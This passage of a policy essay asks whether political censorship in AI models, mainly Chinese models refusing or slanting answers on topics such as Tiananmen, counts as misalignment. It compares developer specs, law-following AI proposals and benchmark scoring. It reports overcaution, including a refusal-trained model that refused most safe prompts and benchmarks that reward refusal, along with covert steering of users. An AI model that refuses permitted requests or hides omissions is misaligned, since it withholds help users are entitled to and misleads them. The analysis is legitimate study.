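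This view has some support from how developers work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. The models should follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules override instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions override users'. OpenAI argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

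The training methods don't depend on the aims either. López-Ávila and colleagues built training data to make a model refuse political manipulation. They then used the same process to produce sets of roughly 37,000 to 41,000 religious requests paired with refusals, but ran no experiments on them. A government that banned blasphemy could presumably use the process with its own list of forbidden requests.

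This definition is incomplete because a model can have several principals who want incompatible things. Suppose a researcher in Osaka downloads a Qwen model and asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researcher gives the instructions, but the weights still reflect what Alibaba wanted when it trained them. To the researcher, a refusal is literally misalignment, because the model disobeys them to serve someone else.

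A defender could reply that people should name the principal and call the model "aligned with Alibaba's aims". I find no obvious flaw in this reply. It also means that some political refusals are alignment failures by the censors' own standards.

The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused many requests to write in support of Chinese government policy, which their developers probably didn't intend. The drawback of the definition is that calling a model "aligned" no longer reassures anyone, since they would still have to ask whose interests the model serves.

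### Serving users and avoiding harm

Many people would expect an aligned model to be useful to its users and to avoid helping anyone hurt others. If that is what alignment means, hiding true information from users is an alignment failure, even when the law requires it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, partly supports this view. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Its examples of steering include concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. Refusal, deflection and narrative steering about Tiananmen would all fit that description. However, the rule concerns the model's own agenda, which is arguably different from a government's.

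Harm-avoidance training also makes models withhold true information. OpenAI tells its models not to give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even in answer to a historical question. So withholding true information can't by itself make a restriction a failure of alignment.

Someone who holds this view could answer that the reason for withholding information matters. A drug recipe is dangerous because of what people can do with it, whereas a government hides the facts about 1989 because of what people might think of the government. Chinese officials could respond that preventing unrest also avoids harm, because unrest kills people. But that argument applies to unrest in any country, and most of the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused few requests about foreign democracies.

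Danger to the user is a harder case, because refusing to help organise a strike in Guangzhou could protect the person who asks. But the model could instead explain the danger and let the user decide, which would respect the user's judgement more. In any case, concern for the user can't justify a false account of what the Chinese army did in 1989.

### Harm avoidance as politics

A third group argues that harm avoidance is itself political, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a well-known example from early 2024, when Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google had tried to show a wider range of people in its pictures and said it hadn't intended these results. Critics still concluded that technology companies were building their employees' politics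 into AI. On this view, Chinese political restrictions and American safety rules differ only in degree.

OpenAI's rule on political persuasion strengthens the argument. Its models may write a speech in favour of a candidate, but not content designed to manipulate the views of a particular person or group. For example, they should refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain by exploiting their money worries. Chinese regulators would surely want models to refuse a similar request about China.

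A difference of degree can still be large. To judge how large, it helps to ask whom a rule protects, whether it changes with the country in the request, and whether the developer states it openly.

| What the model refuses | Whom the rule protects | Does it change with the country? | Is it openly stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political requests about China | Mainly the state | Yes. Chinese models refused 86% about China and 24% about foreign democracies | The law is public, but companies' test questions generally aren't |
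| Content that justifies or jokes about violence | Possible victims | Hardly. Ten models refused 92% about restrictive countries and 94% about permissive ones | OpenAI publishes a rule against promoting violent extremism |
| Targeted political persuasion | People whom the message would manipulate | Not in OpenAI's written rule | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Flyers against the Thai king | The king, and perhaps the user | Yes. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick refused most or all of them, but none about King Charles | Developers tell users in general terms to obey local law |

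None of these questions settles the matter alone. Bans on Holocaust denial, such as Germany's, exist only in certain countries, but they protect a persecuted group. A government can also be open about censorship. And people will disagree about whom a rule protects. The Chinese government, for example, would say its restrictions protect public order.

The answers are more informative together. Refusals of violent content do well on all three questions, while refusals of political requests about China do badly on the first two. The two kinds of refusal aren't equivalent, even though the third group is right that there is no sharp boundary.

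### A political refusal trained as safety

López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment is difficult to classify. They work for the company Multiverse Computing, and no law required them to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for propaganda and targeted persuasion. They wanted to let organisations set different limits within one topic. A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant, for instance, might share a base model but need different limits on political requests. Both would still have to answer factual questions about an election.

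They call the boundary between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". Existing safety tools draw this boundary elsewhere. LlamaGuard-3, a Meta model that detects unsafe content, has an elections category that covers only false information about electoral systems and processes. A manipulative message without such falsehoods could therefore violate one safety policy and satisfy another.

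If alignment means following whoever sets the model's aims, this training aligns the model with the organisation that deploys it. If alignment means serving users and avoiding harm, whether the training achieves it depends on the request. A refusal may protect voters from manipulation, but it may also deny a campaigner help with ordinary persuasion. The rule protects the public more than the state. López-Ávila and colleagues want such policies to be transparent, but they did not test whether the refusals varied by country.

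Suppose a government ordered every public-sector assistant to adopt this boundary. The same weights would produce the same refusals, but the state would now require them. An auditor who studied only the model could not detect the change. The training was well intentioned, but it also went beyond its boundary, and one version of the model refused most of a set of safe prompts. That failure would matter to users whether a company or a government had chosen the rule.

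### Obeying the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should obey the law. They define an agent as a system that can do anything on a computer that a human expert can. An agent aligned only with its principal's intent would break the law whenever the principal wanted it to, and they call such agents "AI henchmen". A law-following agent would remain loyal to its principal but refuse illegal orders and methods. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the proposal builds on the existing law of agency, under which a human agent has an independent duty to obey the law.

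They prefer law to values chosen by a company because people largely agree on where to find the law, legal rules are usually clearer than ethical ones, and courts can settle disputes about what the rules mean. They worry most about AI in government, where human officials can refuse an unlawful order but AI henchmen would not. The proposal is therefore partly a way to restrain the state, whereas China's political restrictions protect it.

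This argument doesn't give every law the same authority. O'Keefe and colleagues claim that law is the most legitimate single source of values "in a republic", citing features of the American system such as an elected legislature and independent courts. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) similarly refers to "democratically enacted laws", and *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes the legal scholar John Nay's view that alignment should target "democratically endorsed law". China's Interim Measures came from government bodies, not an elected legislature, so this argument gives them little support.

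But someone then has to judge which countries' laws are democratic enough, and relying on law was supposed to reduce the need for such contested political judgements. A democracy can also pass a law that protects its rulers from criticism.

A developer could narrow the problem by choosing particular laws for a model to follow instead of approving or rejecting whole legal systems. O'Keefe's forum post *Law-Following AI 1* defines law-following as compliance with "some defined set" of human rules, not with all laws. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the contents of the set open, but they give priority to core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and consider it far more important for an agent to avoid murder than jaywalking. A set based on murder, fraud and similar crimes could leave out political speech laws altogether, but the developer might then have to break those laws or leave the countries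 that enforce them.

Laws written for people may also work badly when a model applies them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which don't transfer easily to AI. Police also don't catch or pursue everyone who breaks a law against insulting a king, whereas a model that refused every request to write such an insult would enforce the law much more completely. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, so they don't expect agents to obey every law perfectly.

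### Which country's law binds a downloaded copy

Suppose Alibaba trains a model in China, a company in Japan adapts it, and a customer in Taiwan uses the result. O'Keefe and colleagues list four activities that lawmakers could attach a duty to: developing an agent, possessing it, deploying it and using it. In this example, those activities could fall under the laws of three places.

China's Interim Measures do not bind the Japanese company or the customer in Taiwan, but both may still encounter restrictions that Alibaba trained into the weights.

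A model's weights contain no reliable information about where someone is running it, which makes it hard for the model to work out which law applies. This is a problem even if agents can find relevant laws, read them and keep up with changes, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect. A model might guess the location from the language of the question, but it would then apply China's restrictions to a Chinese speaker in Toronto. The company that deploys the model could instead state the location and the applicable laws in its instructions. That works if the company cooperates, but anyone who runs their own copy can write different instructions.

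Lawmakers could respond by regulating possession of models. One of O'Keefe and colleagues' sample rules would make it a violation, with exceptions, to "knowingly possess an AI agent that is not law following". They don't recommend this rule for every country or every law, and they warn that strict limits on possession could create risks. In a country with strict speech laws, though, such a rule could make it illegal to keep a model whose political restrictions had been removed.

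### What developers promise about law, truth and users

OpenAI has a more detailed public policy on local law than the other developers discussed here. It wants its models to follow applicable law, including local law for local versions, as long as this is consistent with its "red-line principles". Those principles rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". A law against helping citizens organise a peaceful petition would be hard to reconcile with the last of these prohibitions.

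When a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added for legal reasons. A user could then tell a legal restriction from an ordinary safety refusal. Chinese models' stock replies often make this impossible.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies these rules to local versions of ChatGPT, such as a pilot for students in Estonia. The company promises that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This promise is hard to keep alongside the policy on legal omissions. If a law forces a model to leave out one side's evidence, the balance of facts has changed, even if the user is notified.

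OpenAI's commitment to transparency applies only to its own consumer products. OpenAI encourages other developers who use its models to make the same commitment, but doesn't require it. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models, though Anthropic notes that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits the company with publishing even uncomfortable points, such as the general priority of its own interests over those of users. But he finds the section on Anthropic's more specific guidelines brief and abstract, and considers it unclear which sources the guidelines draw on or which of them take priority.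 Readers might therefore be unable to tell whether a guideline reflects a government's demand.

Chinese standards put political content and ordinary harms in a single list, tie accuracy partly to mainstream opinion, and limit refusals of permitted questions. But none of their three tests of a model's answers checks whether the model tells users when it has left something out. An answer that gives the official account without mentioning an omission could pass all three, whereas OpenAI's policy would require the model to disclose the omission.

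### Scores that reward silence

A single safety score can make a politically restricted model look safer than it is. For example, a benchmark might contain 400 harmful requests and 100 political questions, and count every refusal as safe and every answer as unsafe. Model A refuses 360 of the harmful requests and answers all the political questions. Model B refuses only 320 of the harmful requests, but all the political questions.

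Model A scores 72% (360 out of 500) and Model B scores 84% (420 out of 500), even though B helps with twice as many harmful requests. Separate scores would show that A refused 90% of the harmful requests and B refused 80%.

Even a benchmark without political questions can reward excessive refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues' most cautious model looked extremely safe on three general harm tests, but those results did not show how many safe prompts it also refused. The researchers therefore argue that evaluators should test models with both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

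Separate scores take more work to produce. If an evaluator divides 500 prompts equally between two categories, the margin of error for a refusal rate of 80% rises from about 3.5 to 5 percentage points. Keeping the original precision would require twice as many prompts. The evaluator also has to decide which category each prompt belongs to, and requests for political persuasion could reasonably go in either. Reporting them as a third category would at least make that choice visible.

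OpenAI reports how well its models comply with each section of the Model Spec, so separate reporting is practical for a large company. But its tests use few examples for each rule, and measuring whether a restriction varies by country would take many more, in several languages.

Separate refusal rates would still miss steering. To measure steering, evaluators need to check which facts an answer includes and whether it presents an official claim as true, which is slower and less reliable than counting refusals. They also need a reference account to compare answers against, and selecting one for a subject such as Taiwan's status involves a political choice.

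### Disclosing legal restrictions

Developers could also disclose legal restrictions themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require them to reveal which laws their agents are supposed to follow and any tests of how reliably the agents do so. For an open-weight model, a useful disclosure would include the country, the law, the restricted topics, and whether the restriction is in the weights or in a service filter. A Japanese company choosing a base model would then know what to test for.

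Disclosure would be hardest for the developers with the most to report. A Chinese company that published a list of its forbidden topics would draw attention to the subjects the government wants people to avoid. It might instead disclose only that the model complies with Chinese law, which buyers already assume. Outsiders can partly check for omissions, since Rager and colleagues found many of a DeepSeek model's forbidden topics without the company's help.

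Developers who disclosed only their legal duties would also leave out restrictions that no law required. NVIDIA, for example, could truthfully have reported that no law restricted its model's answers about Taiwan, even though those answers were slanted in Simplified Chinese. Developers would need to publish the results of political tests as well, whatever the cause of the slant. That would be expensive for small companies that adapt models for a single language or task.

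Notices within each answer, as in OpenAI's policy, would reach users who never read a developer's documentation. They are fairly easy to add when a filter removes an answer, because the filter can trigger the notice. Training a model to detect its own omissions is harder, especially when it learned an official framing from ordinary web pages and there is no rule for a notice to cite. Anyone who retrains the weights could also remove the notices while leaving the framing. Some governments might forbid notices, and a developer would have to choose between its promise to users and access to the market.

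A more ambitious proposal is to keep legal restrictions out of the weights and apply them through instructions or filters in each country. A downloaded model would keep its harm-avoidance training without including one country's political rules. Developers would have to maintain a separate set of restrictions for each market. China's standard would also have to change, because its tests use a model's unfiltered output. The regulator would have little reason to agree, since it would lose its influence over copies people run on their own computers.
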